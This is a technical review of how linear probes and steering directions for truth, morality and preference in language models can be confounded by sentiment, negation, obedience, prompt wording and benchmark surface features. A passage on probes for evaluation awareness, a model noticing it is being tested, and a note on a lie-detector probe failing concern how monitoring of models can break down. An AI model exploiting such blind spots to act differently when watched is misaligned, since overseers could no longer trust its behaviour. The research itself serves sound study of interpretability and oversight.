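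| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The two phrases with "killing" show that the score doesn't depend on the verb alone. But "eating meat" scored −0.7, almost as low as "eating humans".

PCA uses no labels, but the researchers had chosen the verbs from an earlier study that ranked them as positive, neutral or negative. When they chose verbs at random, the first component explained only 14.73% of the variation on average, and its scores correlated at best moderately with people's answers. Much of the information about good and bad therefore came from the choice of verbs.

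That choice also left morality and sentiment almost perfectly aligned, since "love" and "help" are pleasant words and "steal" and "lie" are unpleasant. The human answers can't be used to separate the two either, because "Should I?" can be a question about prudence or enjoyment. Nearly everyone answered "yes" to having fun and having savings.

A harder test used 966 pairs of statements that differ in a few words or in the reason for an act, such as shooting at a paper target or at a person. The direction ranked the more acceptable statement higher in 84.16% of pairs, so it responds to more than isolated verbs. However, many edits that make a statement less acceptable also make it more unpleasant.

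In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), including several of the same researchers, ran a later test in five languages. Using sentence embeddings, they found correlations of 0.74 to 0.86 with the earlier human ratings. An English model without the sentence-level training gave a correlation of −0.13, so the direction may depend a good deal on that training.

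The method was much less reliable on film subtitles. "Traitors like you!" scored 0.19 in an English model and 0.72 in a multilingual one, probably because "like you" sounds favourable. The German version scored below zero in both a German model and the multilingual one. "Pures Gift" (German for "pure poison") scored 0.65 in the multilingual model, perhaps because the model processed "Gift" as the English word. The researchers examined the sentences whose scores differed most from those of their translations, so these examples don't show how often the method fails.

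Hämmerl and colleagues found a more systematic problem when they tested models on a questionnaire about moral values. They removed "not" or "never" from two statements and reversed the sign of the scores, because they knew such models struggle with negation. Other statements condemned some wrong, so anyone who cared about the issue would agree with them, but the models gave several of these negative scores and the researchers had to reword them. A direction that tracks sentiment would produce such scores, because a sentence condemning cruelty contains unpleasant words. A direction that scores the acts a sentence mentions, regardless of whether the sentence condemns them, would also produce them.

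### Sentiment and other kinds of good

Sentiment is a plausible confound only if models represent it in a form that a linear probe can use. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that a single direction captured most of the sentiment information across a range of models. Removing that direction from the activations eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Removing it only at commas caused nearly half of that loss. Models evidently collect the sentiment of a passage at punctuation marks, which is also where many truth probes take their activations.

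*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports a similar result for newer models. Removing a pleasant-to-unpleasant axis lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on sentiment by 37.2 percentage points. Removing random directions of the same size lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points in any of the three models tested. Neither study tested moral judgments, but both show that models contain a strong sentiment signal, which any probe can use if it improves the probe's score.

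Testing a moral direction requires sentences in which morality varies independently of the other properties the direction might track. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medication, and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. In a second set, they left the grammar alone and added an irrelevant object whose price varied, such as a watch costing $25 or $7,500. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

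The models mixed up morality and grammaticality, but mainly in their grammar ratings. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and only 0.05 with grammaticality, but its grammar ratings correlated at 0.43 with people's moral ratings. It gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop a grammar rating of −3.77, and one about paying for clean water a rating of 9.29.

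The same asymmetry appeared in the activations. Cho and colleagues fitted separate difference-in-means directions to good and bad acts and to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the crossed sentences' scores on the two directions correlated at 0.75. Scores on the moral direction depended only on morality, while scores on the grammar direction depended on both properties. An overlap between the two directions would explain this if morality were the stronger signal, because morality would then add more to the grammar scores than grammar would add to the moral scores.

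The probability of the text is unlikely to explain the correlation between the model's moral and grammar ratings, which was still 0.40 when the sentences were matched for perplexity. The results for price are less certain. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value followed its moral ratings (0.73) much more closely than the price of the object (0.24), but the prompt asked about the economic value of the whole sentence, so a model could reasonably have included the act in its answer. There were also no human ratings of economic value for comparison.

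The moral direction therefore passes a crossed test against grammar and price, but it has not passed one against sentiment, because donating a kidney is both good and pleasant to read about, and selling fake medicine is both bad and unpleasant. General pleasantness could have been what spread into the grammar ratings.

### Six moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory, in the version used here, divides morality into six foundations: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained one probe per foundation on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. Each probe learned to distinguish 32 sentences about its foundation from 32 neutral sentences with similar length, structure and topic.

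These probes detect whether a sentence concerns morality, so a high score doesn't mean that an act is good. They were nearly perfect on a small test set. Their directions were distinct but overlapping, with an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.26.

Some overlap could come from the method, since all six probes contrast loaded sentences with neutral ones. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson trained six non-moral probes in the same way, using matched neutral sentences. These probes covered sentiment, register (formal or informal style), grammaticality, tense, number and topic, and their average cosine similarity was only 0.013. When the probes instead shared one pool of neutral sentences, the figure rose to 0.53 because one side of the contrast was the same for all of them.

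This makes it unlikely that the construction alone produced the overlap between moral foundations. However, sentiment, tense and topic are largely unrelated, so probes for them should be nearly perpendicular in any case. The six foundations are related by definition, and sentences about any of them tend to be emotionally charged. Six related but non-moral concepts, such as different emotions, would be a stricter comparison. Reblitz-Richardson mentions a similar control, with pleasant and unpleasant sentences and matched neutral ones, but did not run it. The shared component could therefore be emotional intensity.

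A second dataset suggests that the individual directions also depend on how the sentences were written. In the 7-billion-parameter model, difference-in-means directions for different foundations within the original dataset had an average cosine similarity of 0.41 at one layer. Directions for the same foundation from the two datasets had a similarity of only 0.07 to 0.21 at another layer. The second dataset had five examples per foundation, so noise probably accounts for part of the gap.

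### Contrast-consistent search on harmful statements

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applies contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method designed to probe for truth, to statements about social groups. Each item pairs a harmful statement, such as "Women are too emotional to lead", with a safe one, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Adding "Yes" or "No" to each statement produces four texts per item.

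Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the safe statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ the harmful statement followed by the same words. The researchers measured how coherently a probe p treats all four:

polar consistency = ½ [(p(s⁺) − p(h⁻))² + (p(s⁻) − p(h⁺))²] × sign(p(s⁺) − p(h⁺)) × sign(p(h⁻) − p(s⁻)),

contradiction index = p(s⁺) p(h⁺) + p(s⁻) p(h⁻).

The first measure compares accepting the safe statement with rejecting the harmful one. Despite its name, it is close to zero when the two agree. The second is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Some invented values show what the measures can and can't detect:

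| Probe | p(s⁺) | p(s⁻) | p(h⁺) | p(h⁻) | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only safe statements | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts only harmful statements | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts both | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first two probes get the same ideal scores, so readers need to consider accuracy alongside these measures. More importantly, any property that separates the safe statements from the harmful ones would produce the results in the first row, whether it is harmlessness, truth, a favourable tone or social acceptability.

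One dataset, which consists of statements and their negations, rules out some simple alternative explanations. "Not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a probe that detected only that word would be about 53% accurate. As a further control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322, while switching between negated and reworded pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073.

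These results suggest that the probes responded to how "not" changes a sentence's meaning, and not just to the extra word. The sentiment of individual words can't explain that, because the two statements in a negated pair differ only by the word "not". The sentiment of the whole sentence still can, since saying that a group is not inferior is both safer and kinder than saying that it is.

The separation was also weak or absent in many layers, especially in smaller models. Among the 16 models, the larger ones exceeded 62.5% accuracy in 52.4% of their layers and reached 75% in 28%. For models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the figures were 19% and 1.6%.

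### A direction fitted to choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs of tasks and let each model choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, mathematics problems and requests for harmful help. The study used no moral labels for training.

From these choices they estimated a utility for every task, meaning a number for how strongly the model favours it. They used a Thurstonian model, which treats the appeal of task *i* as varying from one choice to the next around an average μᵢ, with a standard deviation of σᵢ. The probability of choosing task *i* over task *j* is then

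P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difference in average utility equals the square root in the denominator, the model should choose the better task about 84% of the time.

The researchers then trained a linear regression to predict each task's utility from the activation at the end of the prompt containing that task. They call the resulting direction the preference vector. On new tasks, its scores correlated with utility at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When they left one of 14 topics out of the training data and tested on that topic, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872.

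A probe could reach high correlations by recognising what a task is about, because topic helps predict the choices of a model that prefers fiction and avoids harmful requests. To measure how well content alone predicts the utilities, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on a text encoder, a separate model that summarises a text's content as a vector. This baseline was less accurate than the preference vector, and the gap was wider on topics missing from the training data.

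### The flip under an evil persona

A stronger test keeps the task fixed and changes the model's preferences. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with benign requests on the same topics and inserted a compliant reply to each. They measured the probe's score at the end of the reply, first with no persona and then with a prompt describing a character who enjoys cruelty and despises constructive work. The table gives Gemma's average score for harmful replies minus its average for benign ones.

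| Probe | Assistant | Evil persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 | 5.67 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 | 2.22 |

The preference vector scored harmful replies lower under the assistant and higher under the evil persona. The encoder's difference moved in the same direction, but only about two-fifths as far, and stayed negative. Some of the preference vector's change may therefore come from how the persona prompt alters the description of the conversation.

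This clean reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the probe at the end of the reply. The difference shrank towards zero without changing sign at the end of the reply in Qwen and at the end of the user's request in both models. A different persona, an AI that believes it has subjective experience, also reduced the difference without reversing it.

They also tested whether the vector predicts other personas' choices. On Gemma, the evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's, so a probe that reflected only the assistant's tastes should also have correlated negatively with the evil persona's utilities. The preference vector, fitted only to the assistant, correlated with them at +0.243. This accounts for only about 6% of the variation, but the positive sign is evidence that the vector reflects more than the assistant's tastes. Among seven personas,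 including the assistant, a probe trained on one always predicted another's choices better than the similarity of their tastes would suggest.

Personas created by further training gave mixed results. In Llama 3.1 8B, the assistant's probe again predicted these personas' utilities better than their similarity in taste to the assistant would suggest. In Qwen 3.5 122B, probes hardly transferred between the assistant and a model trained to be sadistic. The assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at +0.05 with the assistant's.

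### Steering the choice

In Gemma, the preference vector also changed what the model chose. Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations at the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from those describing the other. At a strength equal to 6% of the average length of an activation, the model chose the boosted task about 99% of the time. Reversing the signs reduced this to about 1%, and a random direction had no effect. Steering worked almost as well under the other six personas. They chose the range of strengths after seeing the results, but that choice is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

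Two other results limit what we can conclude from steering. Steering changed the probability of choosing the boosted task by only 0.06 in Qwen, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities more accurately. That test used just ten pairs of tasks. In Gemma, removing the preference vector left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged, while removing a random direction left 75% to 96% unchanged. Adding the vector evidently affects Gemma's choices, but Gemma can choose in much the same way without it. The researchers suggest that the choice also depends on many other directions.

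### Topic, harmfulness and general goodness

Topic is the easiest alternative explanation to reject. The vector works on topics missing from its training data, and it also tracks preferences that the researchers introduced for a particular subject. After a prompt such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese", changes in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. The correlation was still 0.86 when cheese appeared in an unrelated kind of task, such as a mathematics problem. Other directions in Gemma could also predict utilities on familiar topics, but their accuracy fell sharply on new ones, so they probably do depend on topic.

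Harmfulness is a more serious possibility because harmful requests are among the assistant's least favoured tasks. A fixed harmfulness signal can't explain the reversal in Gemma, where the same replies swapped order, or why steering worked when both tasks were benign or both were harmful. Removing the main source of harmful requests from the training data barely changed the direction (cosine similarity of 0.959 with the original), but that source supplied only a tenth of the tasks. In Qwen, where the difference shrank but didn't reverse, harmfulness may still contribute to the score.

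Gilg and colleagues tested whether the probe instead tracks some general quality that makes a task appealing to nearly every persona. They trained probes on one persona and tested them on another. After they statistically removed the tested persona's utilities, the predictions still had an average correlation of 0.672 with the training persona's utilities. They argue that the probe does not track such a quality, because a probe that did would have left a correlation near zero.

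That doesn't follow, as a simple case shows. Suppose each persona's utility is the sum of a shared goodness and a private taste, with equal variance. A probe that reads only shared goodness has a correlation of 0.71 with every persona's utilities, and any two personas have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation that remains after removing the tested persona's utilities is

(0.71 − 0.71 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.25)) ≈ 0.58.

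One persona's choices are an imperfect measure of the shared goodness, so removing them leaves much of it behind.

Another comparison from the same experiment is more convincing. If a probe detected only general goodness, its predictions should correlate about equally with the assistant's utilities and with those of the persona it was trained on. Before any adjustment, the correlations averaged 0.375 with the assistant's utilities and 0.674 with the training persona's. The probes had therefore learned something about the particular persona's preferences, possibly alongside a general signal.

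### Why a preference probe separates true from false

The preference vector also distinguishes true statements from false ones, although its training labels did not concern truth. Gilg and colleagues tested it on everyday claims familiar to both models, presented either as something the user asked the model to say or as the model's own reply. Average scores for true and false claims were about 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores form bell curves of equal width, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82.

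One interpretation is that models have a broad evaluative signal covering both what is good and what is true. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue for such a signal in Qwen2.5 14B. They asked the model whether it supported 175 statements about values and applied PCA to its activations. The first component explained 26.3% of the variation and correlated at 0.892 with the model's decisions. When the model judged how pleasant individual words were, scores on this component correlated at 0.964 with scores on an axis fitted to that task. The same comparison gave a correlation of 0.995 when the model judged simple facts about alphabetical order.

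Steering along the component changed the model's factual answers and the reasoning it wrote before them. For instance, the steered model wrote that "i" comes before "h" to support a wrong answer. But in most of these tasks the model was about to give a favourable or unfavourable verdict, such as "support", "positive" or "true", so the component could represent the upcoming verdict without representing goodness or truth. Lu and colleagues partly allow for this by including "assent" in the component's name, the Valence-Assent Axis.

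The preference vector's result is harder to attribute to an upcoming verdict, because those prompts didn't ask the model to judge anything. A simpler explanation is that an assistant trained to be honest presumably prefers saying true things to saying false ones, so it likes a request to repeat a falsehood less. The probe could then separate true claims from false ones by detecting that preference, even if the model has no common scale for truth and value.

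The result is harder to interpret because the text encoder separated true from false claims about as well as the preference vector did. The encoder also reversed when the prompt ordered the model to lie, much as Gemma's preference vector did under lying personas. Gilg and colleagues take this as evidence that the encoder is a strong baseline, since it can respond to a persona prompt and yet did not reverse under the evil one. That argument is reasonable for the harmful replies. For truth, however, the same result means that a reversal can occur in a system that makes no choices, because a representation of the prompt and claim together is enough to produce it.

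### Compliance or preference

All these reversals could also occur if the probe detects whether a text suits the role the model has been given. A harmful reply follows the evil persona's prompt, a false claim follows an order to lie, and a benign reply suits the default assistant. Compliance is also known to confound truth probes, including some trained on data without instructions. Gilg and colleagues trained the preference vector without persona prompts, but this does little to rule out compliance, and they acknowledge that their argument from the absence of such prompts is not empirical evidence.

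The paper's main experimental evidence is that steering can make the evil persona choose a benign task. The paper argues that if the vector increased obedience to the persona prompt, the model should move towards the harmful task whichever task the steering boosted. This rules out a general increase in obedience, but not a signal attached to each task that marks it as the appropriate one to do. Adding such a signal to the benign task would make the model choose it, even though the persona prompt favours the harmful one.

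Prompts with conflicting tastes are more informative. In one, the persona loves cheese but finds mathematics tedious, and the task is a mathematics problem about cheese. Simple obedience can't determine the choice, because the prompt doesn't specify which taste should prevail, yet changes in the probe's scores had a correlation of 0.88 with changes in the model's choices. The transfer to trained personas in Llama is also evidence against simple obedience, because there was no persona prompt to obey. A looser notion of what suits the character could still explain both results, but that is hard to distinguish from the character's preferences.

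### A dataset that would separate the rivals

A crossed dataset would need preference, pleasantness, harmfulness and obedience to vary independently within the same topic. Suppose one persona enjoys grim subjects and another enjoys cheerful ones. Each is offered two harmless tasks about the sea, one describing a shipwreck and the other a day at the beach. A rule chosen at random says which task to complete, and the researchers insert a reply that either follows the rule or breaks it. For the persona that enjoys grim subjects, the possible explanations make different predictions:

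| Reply | Preferred | Pleasant | Obedient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipwreck, following the rule | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shipwreck, breaking the rule | Yes | No | No |
| Beach, following the rule | No | Yes | Yes |
| Beach, breaking the rule | No | Yes | No |

A probe for preference should score both shipwreck replies above both beach replies, and a probe for pleasantness should do the opposite. A probe for obedience should score the first and third rows higher. With the other persona, preference and pleasantness agree, so a probe that mixes them would show a wider gap between the beach and shipwreck replies. Adding harmful versions of both the grim and the cheerful tasks would test for harmfulness in the same way, if each persona preferred some harmful tasks and disliked others. Inserting a true or false remark at random, while keeping the preferred task the same, would show whether the probe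 also responds to truth.

The labels for preference would have to come from choices the persona makes when no rule applies. Those choices should also concern tastes that the prompt never mentions, since otherwise the preferred task is also the one the prompt recommends. Gilg and colleagues came close with a ten-sentence biography in which they changed only the sentence about an interest. They compared versions that expressed enthusiasm for a subject with versions that expressed dislike, and in Gemma the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons. But the changed sentence stated the taste outright, so a probe that matched the task to the prompt's description of the character could have given the same ranking.

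## What controls can and cannot settle

A crossed dataset, like the one proposed with shipwrecks and beaches, tests only the properties its designers thought to vary. Researchers therefore disagree about how much any set of controls can show about what a direction means. The experiments so far suggest a five-step procedure in which each step guards against a different error.

### A test procedure

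1. **List the rival properties.** Before collecting data, researchers write down what else could go along with the label, such as negation, sentiment, length, the probability of the text, the familiarity of its subject, the speaker's beliefs, or obedience to an instruction. This guards against oversights, because the next two steps can't catch a property that isn't on the list.
2. **Match the classes.** If each rival is equally common among positive and negative examples, a probe can't score well by reading it. This prevents errors like the reversals in probes trained only on affirmative sentences.
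3. **Turn each rival against the label.** A separate test set for each rival catches a probe that still reads it, which can happen even after perfect matching if two directions overlap. Researchers should compare the result with the probe's score on ordinary data as well as with 0.5, because a probe that relies partly on a rival may stay above chance.
4. **Fix the probe beforehand.** Researchers choose the layer, token position, sign and threshold using other data. This stops them from picking whichever version gives the best result. In the layer-by-layer tests of negation, for example, choosing the layer afterwards would have hidden the reversals at early layers.
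5. **Compare with baselines.** A classifier that sees only the text can reveal that a high score doesn't require the model's activations. A direction fitted to scrambled labels can reveal that the score doesn't require the concept.

A probe can pass such tests and still be wrong. On Gemma 4, one lie detector passed separate tests for likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but failed on answers that shared a persona prompt.

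### Floors and ceilings

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg proposes a way to express how far a probe improves on a baseline. The floor is the best score that a simple description of the input allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. A probe covers this share of the gap between them:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg demonstrated the measure on small transformers that combine the results of several studies, a task in which the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. The probe predicted how precise the combined evidence was. Its R², the share of variation it explained, fell sharply on a new kind of data:

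| Data | Probe | Floor | Ceiling | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Shifted | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The new data contained less information, and the model captured about the same share of it, so the lower score isn't evidence of a worse representation. Truth probes may do worse on misspelled statements for the same reason.

For published probes on language models, Garg calculated the floor by training classifiers on counts of short character and word sequences, and set the ceiling to 1. The floor was near chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets, but the classifiers reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99 on the two sets of number comparisons. A probe trained and tested on those two sets therefore tells us little that we couldn't learn from the text alone.

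Transfer between datasets gave a clearer result. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, the text classifier scored 0.49 and the published probes scored 0.97. The probes thus covered (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94 of the gap between the classifier's score and a perfect score. When trained on city statements with their negations and tested on negated translations, the probes scored 0.96 to 0.99, against a floor of 0.50.

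A low baseline score rules out only the confounds that the baseline can detect. Word counts from number comparisons could hardly help with Spanish vocabulary, so a score of 0.49 is unsurprising. A baseline that used the model's own probabilities might score nearly as well as the probe. The test on negated translations is stronger evidence, because there the more probable statements tend to be false.

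A high floor is also inconclusive. Garg found that text classifiers could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation with 0.92 to 0.98 accuracy, about as well as published activation probes. The conversations had been written to reveal those attributes, so the result can't show whether the model represents them. The text encoder used as a baseline for the preference vector might itself represent truth. If so, its success with true and false claims wouldn't be evidence of a surface confound.

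The baseline therefore determines which explanation the comparison can rule out. Garg recommends stating the baseline before looking at the probe's score and, if no single baseline is obvious, reporting a series of increasingly rich ones. For truth, the series could begin with word counts, then add sentiment and the probability of the text.

### Surface leakage in benchmarks

Benchmarks with more natural answers can give a text classifier much more to exploit than the little it had in Marks and Tegmark's fixed templates. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It used a version with 790 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

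A logistic regression trained on six features of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.715 and an accuracy of 68.9% without using the questions. The features were the number of negation words, whether the answer opened with a negation, the rate of hedging words, the word count, the average word length, and how often words were repeated. Removing the number of negation words, which contributed most, lowered the AUROC to 0.641, and removing both negation features lowered it to 0.592.

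Negation is informative here because the correct response to a misconception is often to deny it. Namjoo and colleagues therefore warn against reading the result as a simple flaw in the answers. But a probe trained on this benchmark could still learn that denials are usually correct, which would cause errors elsewhere.

The same six features gave widely varying results on 13 other benchmarks. They scored 0.973 on HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers with invented ones, largely because the invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. They scored only 0.509 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Leakage can also spread when benchmarks share data. For example, 10,000 of HaluBench's 14,900 test examples come from HaluEval QA.

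Namjoo and colleagues reduced the leakage in TruthfulQA by repeatedly removing the pair that most reinforced the surface differences, then restoring pairs where this didn't exceed a chosen limit. This left 476 questions, on which the six features scored 0.528. The procedure matches the classes only on those features, so sentiment or the probability of the text could still distinguish the answers.

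### Directions that depend on the prompt

A direction can also depend on the prompts used to produce it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies directions for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers usually compute these directions as the difference in means between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that suggest ordinary use, and they have to choose the wording of both.

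Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the tasks inside them identical. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs. Noël attributed about 27% of the variation in the directions to something common to all the wordings, and most of the rest to one wording or the other. The direction therefore depended partly on the prompt's wording.

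The evaluation-awareness scores also changed with the wording. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, their correlation with the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs and negative for 15. Two published studies had found relationships of opposite sign, and both results fall within this range.

Noël also built a content-free direction to compare with the published ones. The published method takes pairs of activations, aᵢ and bᵢ, from the same question with different answers, and averages their differences. Noël reversed each difference at random before averaging:

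d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ),

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1. This keeps the prompts and the procedure but removes the meaning. In eight comparisons, covering four models and two prompt formats, the content-free directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores.

A meaningless direction can score this well partly because the studies used the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, which is positive even for noise. The task was also easy because one class consisted of multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests, and word counts alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.993.

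Noël points out that none of this shows that models fail to represent being tested. One published result also changed little under a partial check. The correlation between score and model size across 15 models fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 after a correction for choosing the best layer. Noël recommends using more prompt wordings, because more test questions barely improve comparisons between models. A reliable ranking would need about nine wordings, by the more favourable of two estimates.

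Truth directions need the same precaution, since researchers often build them by the same method and they too can change with the prompt.

### Random labels

Noël's control adapts an idea from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied probes that identify a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. A probe might memorise the usual answer for each word without relying on any grammatical information in the activations.

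To measure this ability, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the probe to predict those tags. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on the real task was therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

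Later researchers questioned what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that giving each word one fixed random tag creates a fairly trivial task that doesn't resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the activations came from an untrained model. The score therefore depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the activations, as well as on its capacity to memorise.

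Even a perfect random-label control would miss most of the confounds that affect truth and value probes. Suppose a probe meant to detect morality detects sentiment instead. It can predict the real labels because sentiment correlates with them, but it can't predict random labels. Its selectivity would therefore be high even though it detects the wrong property.

### Steering and removal

Steering tests whether a direction can affect the model's behaviour, but it can succeed even when the direction mostly represents something other than truth. Suppose a model's truth judgments depend on its activation along a direction u, with true and false statements 2 units apart. Another direction, d, has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with u. Adding 10 units of d moves an activation 10 × 0.2 = 2 units along u, enough to make the model treat a false statement as true. An overlap like this could help explain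 why a direction fitted to likely and unlikely text changed LLaMA-2-13B's truth judgments so strongly.

Ablation removes whatever an activation already contains along the direction. If d has length 1, the new activation is

a′ = a − (a · d)d.

If activations in the example normally extend no more than 1 unit either way along d, removing that component moves them by at most 0.2 units along u, so few answers should change. Ablation is a better test than steering of whether the model normally depends on the direction, because the size of the intervention is set by the model's ordinary activity rather than chosen by the researcher.

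Steering and removal can give different results. In Gemma, steering with the preference vector controlled the model's choices, but removing the vector barely changed them.

Ablation can also mislead because a model may hold the same information in several places, and because removing one direction can shift activations along another. If activations in the example varied by 10 units along d, removing that component could shift them by 2 units along u and make d look important to truth. Researchers can guard against this by checking which abilities suffer, since removing a truth direction should damage judgments of truth much more than those of sentiment or grammar.

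*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* includes a similar check for steering. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad stop a statement before its final words, as in "The city of Riga is located in", then add or subtract a truth direction. They measure how the log probability changes for the correct ending and for a random ending of the same length. If Δ⁺ is the change after adding the direction and Δ⁻ the change after subtracting it, the specific effect is

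(Δ⁺ correct − Δ⁺ random) − (Δ⁻ correct − Δ⁻ random).

For example, adding the direction might raise the two log probabilities by 0.9 and 0.7, and subtracting it might lower them by the same amounts. The effect would be 1.8 if measured on the correct ending alone, but the specific effect is 1.8 minus 1.4, or 0.4.

Across 48 combinations of models and datasets, the standardised steering effect was 0.155 for the difference in means, 0.411 for a direction from Bürger and colleagues' method, and 0.439 for the paper's own method. Although Bürger and colleagues' direction steered nearly as well as the new one, the probe built on it transferred less well between topics. However, a random ending is a weak comparison, since a direction that favours any plausible continuation would also pass. A plausible wrong ending, such as "Estonia", would be a stricter test.

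### Information, use and error

Philosophers have asked what is required, beyond a successful probe, for a model to represent a property. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

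Probe accuracy bears only on the first condition. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an uncle whose stock predictions are always wrong. Someone could forecast prices accurately by reversing his predictions, but the reversed forecasts wouldn't be his beliefs, because he buys shares based on the original ones. Likewise, a probe can turn a model's activations into accurate answers that don't affect the model's own behaviour.

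Harding tests whether a model uses a property by ablating it. To test for misrepresentation, Harding proposes correcting the property in the activation and checking whether this fixes the model's mistake. In a hypothetical example, a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, changing the activation to represent a noun should lead the model to accept the sentence.

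There is more agreement about use than about misrepresentation. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that information has no role in producing behaviour if other parts of the system can't access it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions close to Harding's first two but rejects the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't by themselves explain success and failure.

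A model's errors are useful for testing a truth probe. Suppose a model wrongly represents Sydney as the capital of Australia. A probe for what the model represents as true should give that claim a high score, and lowering the score should make the model less likely to repeat the claim. Most truth datasets don't allow this test because researchers choose facts the model already knows.

### Rivals that agree with every label

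Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better data can't rule out every alternative to truth, because researchers can train and test probes only on statements they can label. A probe might detect whether a statement is true and commonly believed, true and socially acceptable to assert, or true and verifiable. A probe that tracked any of these properties would have scored well on the datasets they used.

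Some of these rivals are easier to exclude than others:

| Statement | True | Commonly believed | True and commonly believed | True and verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fact | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Popular misconception | No | Yes | No | No |
| Little-known fact | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Truth that nobody believes or can check | Yes | No | No | No |

Testing a probe on misconceptions can show whether it tracks truth or common belief, but not whether it tracks truth or "true and commonly believed". Little-known facts can make that second distinction, if the model has learned them. Only statements like the one in the last row can distinguish truth from "true and verifiable", and researchers can't label them because they would have to verify them first. That row also matters most for using probes on questions that people can't answer.

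Mistakes in the labels can make a probe for common belief score better than a probe for truth. The scientific facts that Levinstein and Herrmann used include the claim that humans have five senses, which is widely repeated but not clearly true. If the dataset labels it true, a probe for common belief is more likely to match the label than a probe for truth.

Labels also record what people know, which may differ from what the model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example of the false statement that Bissau is in Congo. If a model has never encountered Bissau, it may not represent the statement as either true or false, but a probe with two classes is still trained to label it false.

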